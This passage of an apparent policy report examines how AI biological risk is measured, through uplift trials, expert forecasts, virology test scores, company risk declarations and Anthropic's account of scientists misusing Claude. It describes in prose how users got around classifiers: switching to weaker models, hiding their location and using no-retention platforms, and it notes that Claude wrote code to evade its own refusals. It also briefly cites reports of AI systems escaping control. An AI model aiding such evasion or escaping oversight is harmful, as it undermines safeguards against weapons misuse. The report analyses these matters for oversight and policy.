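The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5 percent, and 0.84, which gives the 80 percent chance of detection. With p₁ at 6.6 percent and n at 76, the smallest p₂ that satisfies the formula is about 22 percent. So the trial could reliably detect an effect only if models more than tripled the success rate, from about 5 of the 76 people in a group to about 17.

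Hong and colleagues made a similar calculation after the trial. If models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate to about 12 percent, the trial would have had a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 percent, the chance would have been 73 percent. The next table shows how many people a trial would need, calculated with the formula and assuming that 6.6 percent succeed without a model.

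| Real effect of the models | Success rate with a model | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as many succeed | 9.9% | about 1,100 |
| Twice as many | 13.2% | about 320 |
| 3 times as many | 19.8% | about 100 |
| 3.3 times as many | 22% | about 77 |

A doubling would matter a great deal for security, but this trial would probably have missed it. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models were safe.

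If four of 77 people succeed, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 13 percent. So the models of mid-2025 did not enable most beginners, or even a quarter of them, to finish this work in eight weeks. The relative effect is much less certain. The ratio between the two groups' completion rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the completion rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

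Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from their pilot that uplift studies should stop seeking statistical power, because people differ too much and success is too hard to measure. They recommended that researchers instead record in detail where people get stuck and what answers they get from the model. This could help a developer decide which answers to block. But a government deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know how much the model helps people, and it can't learn that from detailed notes on ten of them. Larger trials, or tasks that more beginners can finish, seem a better response to the problem.

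The trial also had both weaknesses that Ho and Berg had expected of laboratory studies. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, simplified some tasks and let people attempt the steps separately, which made success easier than it would be for someone working in secret. But the volunteers could not study the tasks outside their sessions, and they stopped after eight weeks.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

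In 2025 OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The volunteers in Active Site's trial could use o3 and several comparable models throughout, but hardly any finished. One explanation is that the hard part of laboratory work is hands-on skill, or tacit knowledge. Romero-Severson and colleagues write that skill rather than knowledge is often the main barrier for an untrained person.

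Some of what the volunteers reported fits this explanation. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to learn by watching someone than by reading. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think the models less helpful, while people without them grew more confident that a model would have helped. In early sessions at Los Alamos, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice repeatedly gave volunteers instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none.

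Models could score well on exams while beginners using them do poorly in the laboratory, even if hands-on skill were unimportant. An exam question supplies the relevant facts, already selected and described in technical language. A beginner in the laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it well enough for the model to diagnose, and recognize a bad answer. In Active Site's trial, two-fifths of the participants who had access to models never uploaded an image, although models can often diagnose a problem from a photograph. Anthropic saw the same weakness in its September exercises, where people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors and others carried them forward. An exam therefore measures what an expert could get from a model, which may be much more than a beginner could.

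Others argue that models are already lowering the barrier. UK AISI considers its laboratory studies evidence that models' troubleshooting ability helps people in practice. It expects models that interpret images to give more beginners the kind of advice they once needed a trained colleague for.

Active Site's results give these people some unexpected support. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be the task that depended most on tacit knowledge, because it requires sterile handling and skill at judging whether the cells are healthy. People had much more trouble assembling DNA, where they had to choose the right sequences and materials. The models often gave bad advice about these choices, so the volunteers who relied on them were no more likely than the others to request the correct materials.

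This affects how long the result will hold. Better models would change little if the main obstacle was poor manual skill, but the success rate could rise quickly if it was bad advice, because developers can correct a model's errors faster than people can learn lab technique. Hong and colleagues noted that newer tools built for biology already make fewer mistakes in analyzing sequences. Repeating the trial with current models would help settle the dispute. The share of people who finish should stay near 6 percent if supporters of the tacit-knowledge view are right, and rise, starting with the DNA task, if their opponents are.

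The need for tacit knowledge does not stop people who already have it. A graduate student with two years of laboratory experience can handle cells and spot a bad answer, and so might get more help from a model than any beginner. There appears to be no public laboratory trial with such people. If models give dangerous help to them first, trials of beginners will detect the risk late. However, there are far fewer trained biologists than beginners, and police or employers may be more likely to notice one who behaves strangely.

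### Trials that are slower than models

Four new frontier models launched while Active Site's trial was running, according to one of the trial's authors in an account from the AI evaluation group METR (2026). A team of four had worked on the project for more than a year. The volunteers started on June 26, 2025 and finished on August 22, and the results came out on February 18, 2026, almost 34 weeks after the start. Other trials of this size are also slow. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one on hacking, commissioned by UK AISI, that had 157 participants and ran from September 2025 to January 2026.

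At this pace, trial results could come too late to serve as an early warning. SecureBio first had access to GPT-5.5 on April 2, 2026. If a laboratory trial had begun that day and kept to Active Site's schedule, its results would have come out in late November. An open-weight model would already have matched GPT-5.5 by then, according to every estimate of the gap between closed and open-weight models except the eight-month one.

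The schedule could be much shorter, though. The laboratory work took only eight weeks, so in this example it would have ended in late May, before the earliest estimated date for an equally capable open-weight model. Most of the remaining time went to preparation, analysis and publication. A permanent team with a tested design and an agreement to brief officials immediately could probably report within a few months. That would still be too late to inform the decision to release a model, since companies usually launch a model within days or weeks of finishing it.

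METR proposed running a large trial about twice a year and relying on quicker written tests in between. Each trial would show how much a model with a given test score helps real people, which evaluators could use to interpret the scores of newer models. METR also suggested that a trial could run continuously, recruiting new volunteers as models appeared, if officials needed constant evidence.

The proposal works only if a release can be partly undone. If a closed model turns out to be more helpful than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards, and METR thought a few months of extra risk might be tolerable if misuse was unlikely. Nobody can tighten the safeguards on an open-weight model after its release. Interpreting scores in this way would also take several trials. The only large one so far found no measurable increase in the number of people who finished the laboratory work, even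 though the models had very high test scores. An evaluator can't work out from that result how much higher a score would have to be before the laboratory result changed, and many of the tests have little room left for higher scores.

METR considered the shortage of people who can run a trial well to be the main constraint. Money is a smaller obstacle. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading sets of written biology questions. Two such trials a year would take about a quarter of CAISI's present budget of roughly $15 million. Trials large enough to detect a doubling would cost more, though much of the expense does not depend on the number of participants.

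Companies may run fewer trials. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it may omit them for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment. That is reasonable for any single model, but a series of small improvements could add up to a large one that no trial has measured. METR advised companies to build safeguards and practice using them before a trial shows they are needed, since good classifiers take months to develop.

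No one appears to have published a repeat of Active Site's trial with newer models. The newest models its volunteers used came out in August 2025, and developers have since replaced them several times.

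## What experts forecast, and how measurement overtook them

A laboratory trial can show how many beginners finish a task, but not how likely anyone is to cause an epidemic. Governments depend on people's judgment to estimate that likelihood. The best-known attempt to collect such judgments about AI and biology is a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. Most respondents thought models were at least five years away from reaching a certain score on a virology test, but a model reached it within months.

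### What the forecasters were asked

The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. More than three-quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 59 percent reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME.

Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated it again under 13 hypothetical scenarios, each describing something language models might be able to do by early 2026. The experts' median initial estimate was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent in the scenario where a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The superforecasters gave similar answers.

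Someone who believed both figures could have given models at most a one-in-five chance of reaching that level in time, because a fifth of 1.5 percent is already 0.3 percent. Respondents therefore estimated a low basic risk partly because they thought the ability was far off.

The institute also asked about safeguards in a different scenario, where AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The median expert put the risk there at 1.25 percent. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if frontier models were proprietary and well protected against users who try to get around their safeguards, and if major economies required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but governments have mostly not taken them.

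### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the VCT with the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and researchers at MIT and a Brazilian university. They wanted questions whose answers are hard to find with a search engine. A typical question describes a failed experiment, including the virus, cell type, conditions and time elapsed, and asks what most likely went wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its model's test results, the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which require the model to interpret an image.

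Virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own areas of expertise. Chow reported the first model results in April 2025 in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. OpenAI's o3, released the week before, scored 43.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6 percent.

Beating the average virologist is easier than matching the best of five teams, which was the threshold in the survey. News coverage sometimes conflated the two. The institute and SecureBio also checked the higher threshold and found that o3 already matched the top team. They thought models had probably also reached a second threshold from the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

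### Two misses in opposite directions

The median respondent did not expect a model to match the top team until after 2030. Officials who planned around that forecast would have thought they had at least five years to prepare, when they had a few months.

Earlier scores could have corrected the forecast. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9 percent in its June 2024 version, already above the virologists' average, and 33.6 percent in its October version. A straight line through those two scores reaches o3's 43.8 percent about six months later, in April 2025, the month o3 came out. The exact match is luck, since two points from one company make a poor trend and o3 came from another company. But even a crude extrapolation would have been far more accurate than the experts' forecast.

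The respondents probably didn't have those scores. Some companies did, because the test's developers had sent them the results months before publication. By February 2025, the last month of the survey, xAI had acknowledged the work in its published risk management framework. Better sharing of measurements might therefore have improved the forecasts, which supports having an evaluator that reports to more than the companies it tests. It doesn't yet support having a government evaluator, since nonprofits and universities produced this result.

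The same institute later ran a second survey, and this time the forecasters expected too much of the models. 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the outcome of Active Site's laboratory trial before learning the result (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| What was predicted | Median forecast | Measured result |
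|---|---|---|
| When a model would match the top team on the VCT | after 2030 | April 2025 |
| Beginners finishing the core laboratory tasks with the internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Beginners finishing them with AI models as well | 27% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off. Their median forecasts were 30 percent for the internet-only group and 40 percent for the group with models, compared with the superforecasters' 8 and 16 percent. Virologists may forget how hard the work is for beginners, though with only 17 of them, the difference from the superforecasters could be chance. Superforecasters are not reliably better than specialists. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 short-term questions from a 2022 tournament on AI, climate, nuclear war and pandemics, and found that superforecasters and specialists did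 about equally well.

Forecasters thus underestimated how well models would do on a test and overestimated how much they would help people in a laboratory. This is good evidence for measuring both, but not for abandoning forecasts. The institute reported that models had reached, or probably reached, two of the 13 levels it asked about, which is little evidence of how accurate the forecasts for the other 11 were. Measurements also describe only existing models, so people in late 2024 needed a forecast, or at least a trend line, to know what was coming the next spring.

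### Whether the risk rose fivefold

TIME's headline on the first study was "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The headline was based on experts' estimate of a 1.5 percent risk if a certain test result occurred, which it now had. SecureBio measured the test score, but the 1.5 percent is a guess, because nobody has measured the link between the score and an epidemic.

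Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told Chow that past attempts to make biological weapons often failed because those involved lacked the right expertise, which a model might now supply. The laboratory trial is evidence against the link, because volunteers who could use o3 were no more likely to finish.

The wording of the question is another reason for caution. Respondents had to imagine that a model reached this level by early 2026, years before most of them expected it. That would suggest AI was advancing unusually fast in general, and some respondents may have raised their estimates for that reason. If so, the 1.5 percent partly reflects the other effects of fast progress, not just the abilities the VCT measures.

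The second survey, taken after o3's result was public, suggests that forecasters did not raise their estimates as the first had implied. The median was again 0.3 percent, though it should have been near 1.5 percent if the fivefold increase had been a settled view. The second survey's question was also slightly broader, because it counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were not necessarily the same people, and some may have been counting on the safeguards that companies had since added. The institute told TIME that it planned to question its original experts again, which would be a better check.

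Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after Parry and colleagues told them the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. The forecasters put the risk at 0.7 percent if, in a hypothetical future trial, 25 percent of beginners with models succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without. They put it at 1.3 percent if half the beginners succeeded.

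Those answers fit a simple model in which a third of the 0.3 percent comes from beginners and rises in proportion to their success rate, while the rest stays the same. A fivefold increase in success would then give 0.7 percent, and a tenfold increase 1.2 percent. The other two-thirds could come from trained people or from laboratory accidents, which the survey counts as human-caused outbreaks. Forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers imply that much of the risk would remain even if AI gave beginners no help.

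They also expected little change soon. Their median forecast was that 7 percent of beginners with models would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. After overestimating the models, they may now be underestimating them, as the first group did with the VCT.

### Why the risk figures are hard to check

Forecasters in the second survey disagreed widely, which the median doesn't show. A quarter put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 0.005 percent or less, which means at most one in 20,000 years, and a quarter put it at 1 percent or more, which means at least one in a century. A government could reasonably ignore the lower risk and spend heavily on the higher one. The range narrowed considerably in the follow-up, but by then forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the trial's results, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

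Ten years without an epidemic of this kind would also do little to show which figure is right. The chance of that happening is 86 percent if the true risk is 1.5 percent a year, and 97 percent if it is 0.3 percent. It would take nearly 60 years without such an epidemic to double the odds in favor of the lower figure.

Experts can base their estimates of hacking risk on decades of recorded incidents. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biology has no comparable database, so panels have to reason about attacks that have never happened. It recommends including people who know biological weapons and biodefense as well as people who understand the tests. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists the scarcity of such experts and the cost of questioning them among the main limits of the method. Participants suggested skilled forecasters as a partial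 substitute but doubted that their skill would carry over to such technical and unfamiliar questions.

An estimate built from parts is easier to challenge. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy research center GovAI, combined historical cases with expert judgment. In its scenario, AI enables an extra 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, equivalent in the report to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-point increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Critics can dispute that average and the 10 percent assumption separately. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the report reached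 similar medians, though with great uncertainty.

A calculation of how much prevention is worth paying for can still use figures like these, as long as it includes the whole range and not only the median.

### Forecasts from 2026

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the largest recent survey, surveyed 272 AI experts over three rounds in late 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the survey's estimate of a 12 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and mass harm would lead to catastrophe by 2030, even with reasonable countermeasures, and more than 20 percent without them. Spread evenly over five years, 12 percent is about 2.5 percent a year, more than eight times the 0.3 percent from the two biology surveys.

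The figures measure different things, though. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* puts cyberattacks and autonomous weapons in the same category as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An outcome that kills no one can count as catastrophic if it costs more than $100 billion. The survey also reports means, which a few high answers can pull up. If nine people say 1 percent and one says 90, the mean is almost 10 percent and the median is 1. The 12 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of the danger from biological weapons, although Axios presented it in an article about engineered pathogens.

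Axios also reported that almost every AI leader it asked in private named a killer pathogen as the greatest worry. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey conducted in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. Respondents, however, most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower. These views are compatible because a pathogen could be less likely but much worse.

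The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun collecting forecasts from AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a dashboard in September with regularly updated forecasts from four frontier models, including forecasts of human-caused epidemics. One model had matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting benchmark in July. But the four models' estimates of the chance that AI would cause the deaths of a tenth of humanity by 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Automated forecasts could at least incorporate a new test result the same day, which would have helped in April 2025.

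There appears to be no survey, published in 2026 or earlier, of how much AI raises the chance that someone will build a nuclear weapon. The nearest is Open Nuclear Network's survey of 110 experts and 41 superforecasters about nuclear catastrophe in general (2024). The median expert gave a 5 percent chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) covers AI, but it is a simulation of a race between hiding a weapons program and detecting it. Its assumed rate of 0.05 attempts a year implies a 39 percent chance of at least one attempt in a decade, regardless of what AI can do. To estimate AI's effect, forecasters would need to know how much models help with weapons work, but NNSA keeps its results on this question secret.

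## Signs of danger from models in use

Companies that run AI models can sometimes see people trying to misuse them, while forecasters have to guess how many people will try and evaluators can only test how much a model would help. Companies have also issued most of the public warnings about biological risks from AI, by declaring that a new model might be dangerous and by reporting what they caught users doing.

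### Declarations by Anthropic and OpenAI

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3, meant to keep the model from helping anyone develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic described this as a precaution. Claude had improved so much on the company's own evaluations, including the planning trial that Deloitte graded, that Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger. NBC DFW reported at the time that the company had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold requiring these protections.

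OpenAI followed on July 17, when it rated ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks largely on its own, as "High" for biological and chemical risk. It was the first OpenAI model to get that rating, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Classifies ChatGPT Agent as High Bio-Risk*. OpenAI defines a High model as one that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It soon treated the main reasoning model in GPT-5 as High too, though it wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met this definition, according to a copy of its statement kept by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents.

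Precautionary declarations like these are mostly useful the first time a company makes one, because a company that cannot rule out the danger from one model can hardly rule it out for a more capable successor. DNA suppliers and health officials also cannot tell from these declarations how much more likely an attack has become.

Government testers played little visible part in these decisions. Anthropic credited its own evaluations, not a finding by CAISI or UK AISI. Both tested Claude Opus 4.5 before its release later that year, and UK AISI has tested several companies' biological safeguards. Officials may well have influenced developers in private, but no published system card appears to show that a government test led a company to declare that its model had crossed a biological threshold.

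### What the newest system cards contain

Anthropic now has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic already treats several models as having reached CB-1, so the open question is whether a model has reached CB-2.

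In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but found this much harder to judge than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty.

The newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, came out in November and also stayed below CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted results from an exercise in which teams used the model for 16 hours on research problems, one of which involved viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Opus 5.5. Sixteen hours is two working days, so Mythos 5.2 may have made the work seven or eight times as fast. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought they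 could not have finished in time without it.

However, no report in this or any earlier exercise had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were. Producing an unworkable plan in 2 days instead of 15 may not help anyone much. The 15-day figure is also the graders' estimate rather than a measurement of a group working without the model.

Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it, and doubted that the method would catch a dangerous model in advance. MCNAIR reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision on the forum LessWrong and found that Anthropic had apparently introduced no new automated CB-2 test since May. It urged the company to work with outsiders on new tests and to commission independent risk assessments. A public evaluator could fill both roles. Mowshowitz's review of the Mythos 5.2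 card lists tests by UK AISI, but under alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) rather than biology.

OpenAI made its most serious recent declaration in September 2026, when it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026).

Anthropic has restricted access to its strongest models. It launched Claude Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. One reason it gave was the 2026 threat assessment by the US intelligence agencies, who judged that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programs. In this case, government knowledge of a threat did shape a company's safeguards, although that knowledge came from a public document rather than a test. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can now use Fable 5.2,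 which still has strong biology safeguards, while biomedical organizations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the same model with fewer restrictions.

### The scientists Anthropic blocked

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes five cases of working scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. To the company's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. CBS News rightly included the word "possible" in its headline, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

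The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants proposed to make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful, which can be a step toward a vaccine or toward a weapon. They appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic investigated and found an online platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where the company does not offer it. The platform's developer later set it up to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models.

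In another case, a researcher spent several weeks exchanging thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The research was at an early stage, but the researcher's group probably had samples of the virus. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models would have blocked the work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. Anthropic judged that they gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

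The safeguards made less difference in the other three cases. Claude Opus 5 wrote a complete grant application in about an hour for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifier let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved venom and toxin research, which had mostly medical aims and state support. The classifier mainly keeps beginners from learning to make known weapons, and was not designed to stop trained scientists like these from studying new compounds.

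All five cases involved models weaker than Fable and Mythos. This may be because the stronger safeguards on Fable and Mythos worked, because the scientists expected to be blocked and did not try, or because Anthropic failed to notice the ones who succeeded.

### How Anthropic judged intent

None of the scientists announced a plan to hurt anyone. Anthropic argued that people who openly state malicious intent are usually unsophisticated, because a capable weapons program would disguise its work as ordinary research. Some of the scientists might not have known what their work was for. The Soviet program Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive science.

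The company therefore considered the research in context, such as whether the scientists tried to hide it, who employed them and who paid for the work. One researcher in the toxin cases told Claude to keep the identity of some of the agents vague in official progress reports. In the mosquito-borne virus case, the original proposal was to enhance the virus, but later documents emphasized that the changes would make it lose functions.

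A disguised location is poor evidence of a weapons program, because scientists in countries that Anthropic does not serve have to disguise their location to use Claude for any work, including vaccine research. The vague progress reports are stronger evidence, but scientists also conceal details from rivals, and a state may classify defensive research.

Anthropic did not say that any of the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company did not know whether the virus research "was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, but nothing Anthropic published establishes that.

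Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, a CNN story by McPhillips, described all of them as potentially concerning, but Anthropic said most were ordinary civilian science and only some had notable potential for misuse.

### Whom Anthropic told

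Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. After investigating the platform in May, it also shared its findings with other affected AI companies and unnamed "government authorities". The public learned of the platform about four months after the authorities did. Anthropic did not mention telling a government about any of the other four biology cases individually, though it says in the report's introduction that it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. The report does not show whether CAISI or UK AISI received any of this information.

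The bans had a limited effect. The platform's operator regained access within days, and its users kept reaching Claude through other companies' services. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its location rules, which are much easier to enforce than a judgment about a scientist's intent.

Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the report, because the cases support its argument for excluding certain countries and limiting advanced biology to approved users. It chose which cases to publish, and described them as the most notable and novel it had found, not as typical. Still, it reported several facts that were inconvenient for it, including that the operator came back, that Claude wrote much of the code for avoiding Claude's refusals, and that its classifiers let some of the research through.

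### What user records add to tests

Even if UK AISI had tested Opus 5 on grant writing and found it excellent, the test could not have shown that scientists at state laboratories were already using the model for this, or that some were hiding their identities. User records are the only evidence here of how many people try to use a model this way.

The cases also suggest that testers have focused on the wrong people. Most published trials test beginners, but everyone in Anthropic's biology cases was a working scientist. The sample is skewed, because classifiers stop many beginners and Anthropic selected the cases, but it is still a good reason to run laboratory trials with trained people.

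User records are much less useful for estimating how common misuse is. Suppose a company detects five people seeking dangerous help from its AI model, and a fifth of all people seeking such help from AI models use its service. If the company detects half of those who use its service, the total across all services is 50. If it detects only one in ten, the total is 250. Outsiders can't tell which figure is right, and the company probably can't either, because it doesn't know how many people it missed. An increase in reported cases could mean more misuse or better detection.

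AI companies cannot monitor some users at all, including anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Some business customers buy zero data retention, which means the AI company does not keep their conversations. The platform used such a service, which hid what its users were asking. People whom one company blocks can switch to another that monitors less carefully or publishes nothing. Better monitoring by Anthropic could therefore reduce the number of cases detected without reducing the number that occur.

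The five cases are also weak evidence of uplift. Anthropic could see what Claude wrote but could not tell what the scientists would have achieved without it. A virologist can write a grant application unaided, so by producing one in an hour, Opus 5 may have saved weeks of work without making the research any more likely to succeed. Anthropic did not take the cases as evidence that Claude was about to enable a biological attack.

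### Why governments do not see the conversations

CAISI and UK AISI test models but do not ordinarily see what the public types into them, so they learn of a sign of danger in users' conversations only if a company notices it and tells them. Anthropic acknowledged that AI providers see real-world use that governments do not.

Privacy is a good reason for this arrangement. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages, legal troubles and politics, and many would stop if they thought an official might be reading. In the United States, police generally need a warrant to make a company hand over the contents of private messages. Constitutional limits on searches can also apply to a company that searches on the government's behalf. Letting CAISI read everyone's conversations because a few might concern weapons would be a mass search without suspicion of anyone in particular.

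Most people flagged by monitoring would be innocent, because real cases are so rare. Someone may lose an account over a false alarm at a company, but could lose a visa, a job or their freedom over one at an intelligence agency. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries partly because identifying them could expose them to harm.

The same report shows how much an AI company can already see about how people use its models. Anthropic found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. It also described what several of those customers were working on, though they had never chosen to use its service. Giving governments routine access would expose every user of every cooperating company in the same way.

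The first security objection to the arrangement is that the company lacks information the government may have. Anthropic could see that a proposal involved a military institute, but it could not find out whether the institute had a weapons program. An intelligence agency might know about the program but never see the proposal. The company alone would decide whether to tell the agency, and it might not do so because the case looked minor, its lawyers were nervous, or publicity would hurt sales.

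Banning an account, a company's usual response, can also cut off information. The user learns that someone has noticed, whereas an intelligence agency might prefer to keep watching. Anthropic learned that the virus research had gone beyond a funding proposal only because the platform regained access after the first ban and kept using its models. But leaving an account open means continuing to help someone who may be making a weapon, which few companies would want to do without official advice.

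No company can follow a user across other companies' services. The platform's developer used at least one competitor's models as well as Claude, so each company could see only part of the activity. Companies can warn one another, as Anthropic did, but a government office that received reports from all of them would be more likely to notice when the same group used several companies' models.

The two cases conflict most directly over zero data retention. Anthropic argues that companies need to keep some data to identify misuse of advanced biology. But a hospital or drug company may be able to use the service mainly because nobody keeps its conversations. One compromise would be to keep records only when approved users work with the most capable biology models, and to tell those users in advance. That would protect most people's privacy, but it wouldn't cover scientists who use weaker models,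 as the bird flu researcher did.

Security concerns justify requiring companies to report serious cases, but not giving the government general access to users' conversations. American law already takes this approach to child sexual abuse material, which online services must report if they find it but don't have to search for. A similar rule would be harder to apply to biology, because abuse images are usually recognizable as illegal and a grant application for virus research usually is not. The rule would need a narrow definition of a serious case, or companies would protect themselves by reporting virologists doing legitimate work.

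Evaluators could benefit from much less information than police need. To write a realistic test, UK AISI would need to know what kinds of task users who raise concern bring to a model and where the model helps them most, but not their names or conversations. A company could regularly share summaries of this information with little loss of privacy. Evaluators could then check, before the next model is released, whether it is better at the same tasks.

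## What governments did with the findings

On June 12, 2026, the US administration forced Anthropic to take a new model off the market, along with a less restricted version. It acted within a day of Amazon's chief executive telling White House officials that researchers had found a way around the new model's safeguards. But the researchers worked for Amazon, not the government, and the danger they had pointed to was hacking. No public evidence links any US decision that year to a government test for biological or nuclear risk.

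| Date in 2026 | Step | Finding behind it | Who had the finding | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Commerce Department replaces CAISI's director | None | – | – |
| June 2 | Trump signs an executive order on testing | Anthropic's account of Claude Mythos Preview | Everyone | Hacking |
| June 9 | Press reports a halt to CAISI's public reports | None known | – | Hacking and biological weapons, reportedly |
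| June 12 | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's report | White House, Anthropic | Hacking |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 | Unpublished | US officials, OpenAI | Unpublished |
| June 30 | Government lifts the controls on Anthropic | CAISI's test of the safeguards, among others | US officials, Anthropic | Hacking |
| August 1 | White House completes its testing framework | The same April warning | Everyone | Hacking |
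| September 29 | Companies sign a voluntary accord | Reports of AI systems escaping control | Everyone | Loss of control |
| November 8 | Press reports that CAISI answers informally to the White House | None | – | All of CAISI's work |

### Three heads of CAISI in four months

In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run CAISI, and within days replaced him with Chris Fall. Accounts of the reason differ, but neither involves a test result. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a department official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cited a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The administration was then in its dispute with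 Anthropic over military use of Claude.

Fall resigned in July after three months, and NIST director Arvind Raman took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A technical result usually reaches a cabinet secretary only if someone senior explains it, and CAISI repeatedly lost the person responsible for doing that.

Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cites a Washington Post report from May that the spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over who should do the testing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that, the same month, the department removed a section of its website describing CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, soon after CAISI had announced them, and gave no explanation.

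### The June 2 executive order

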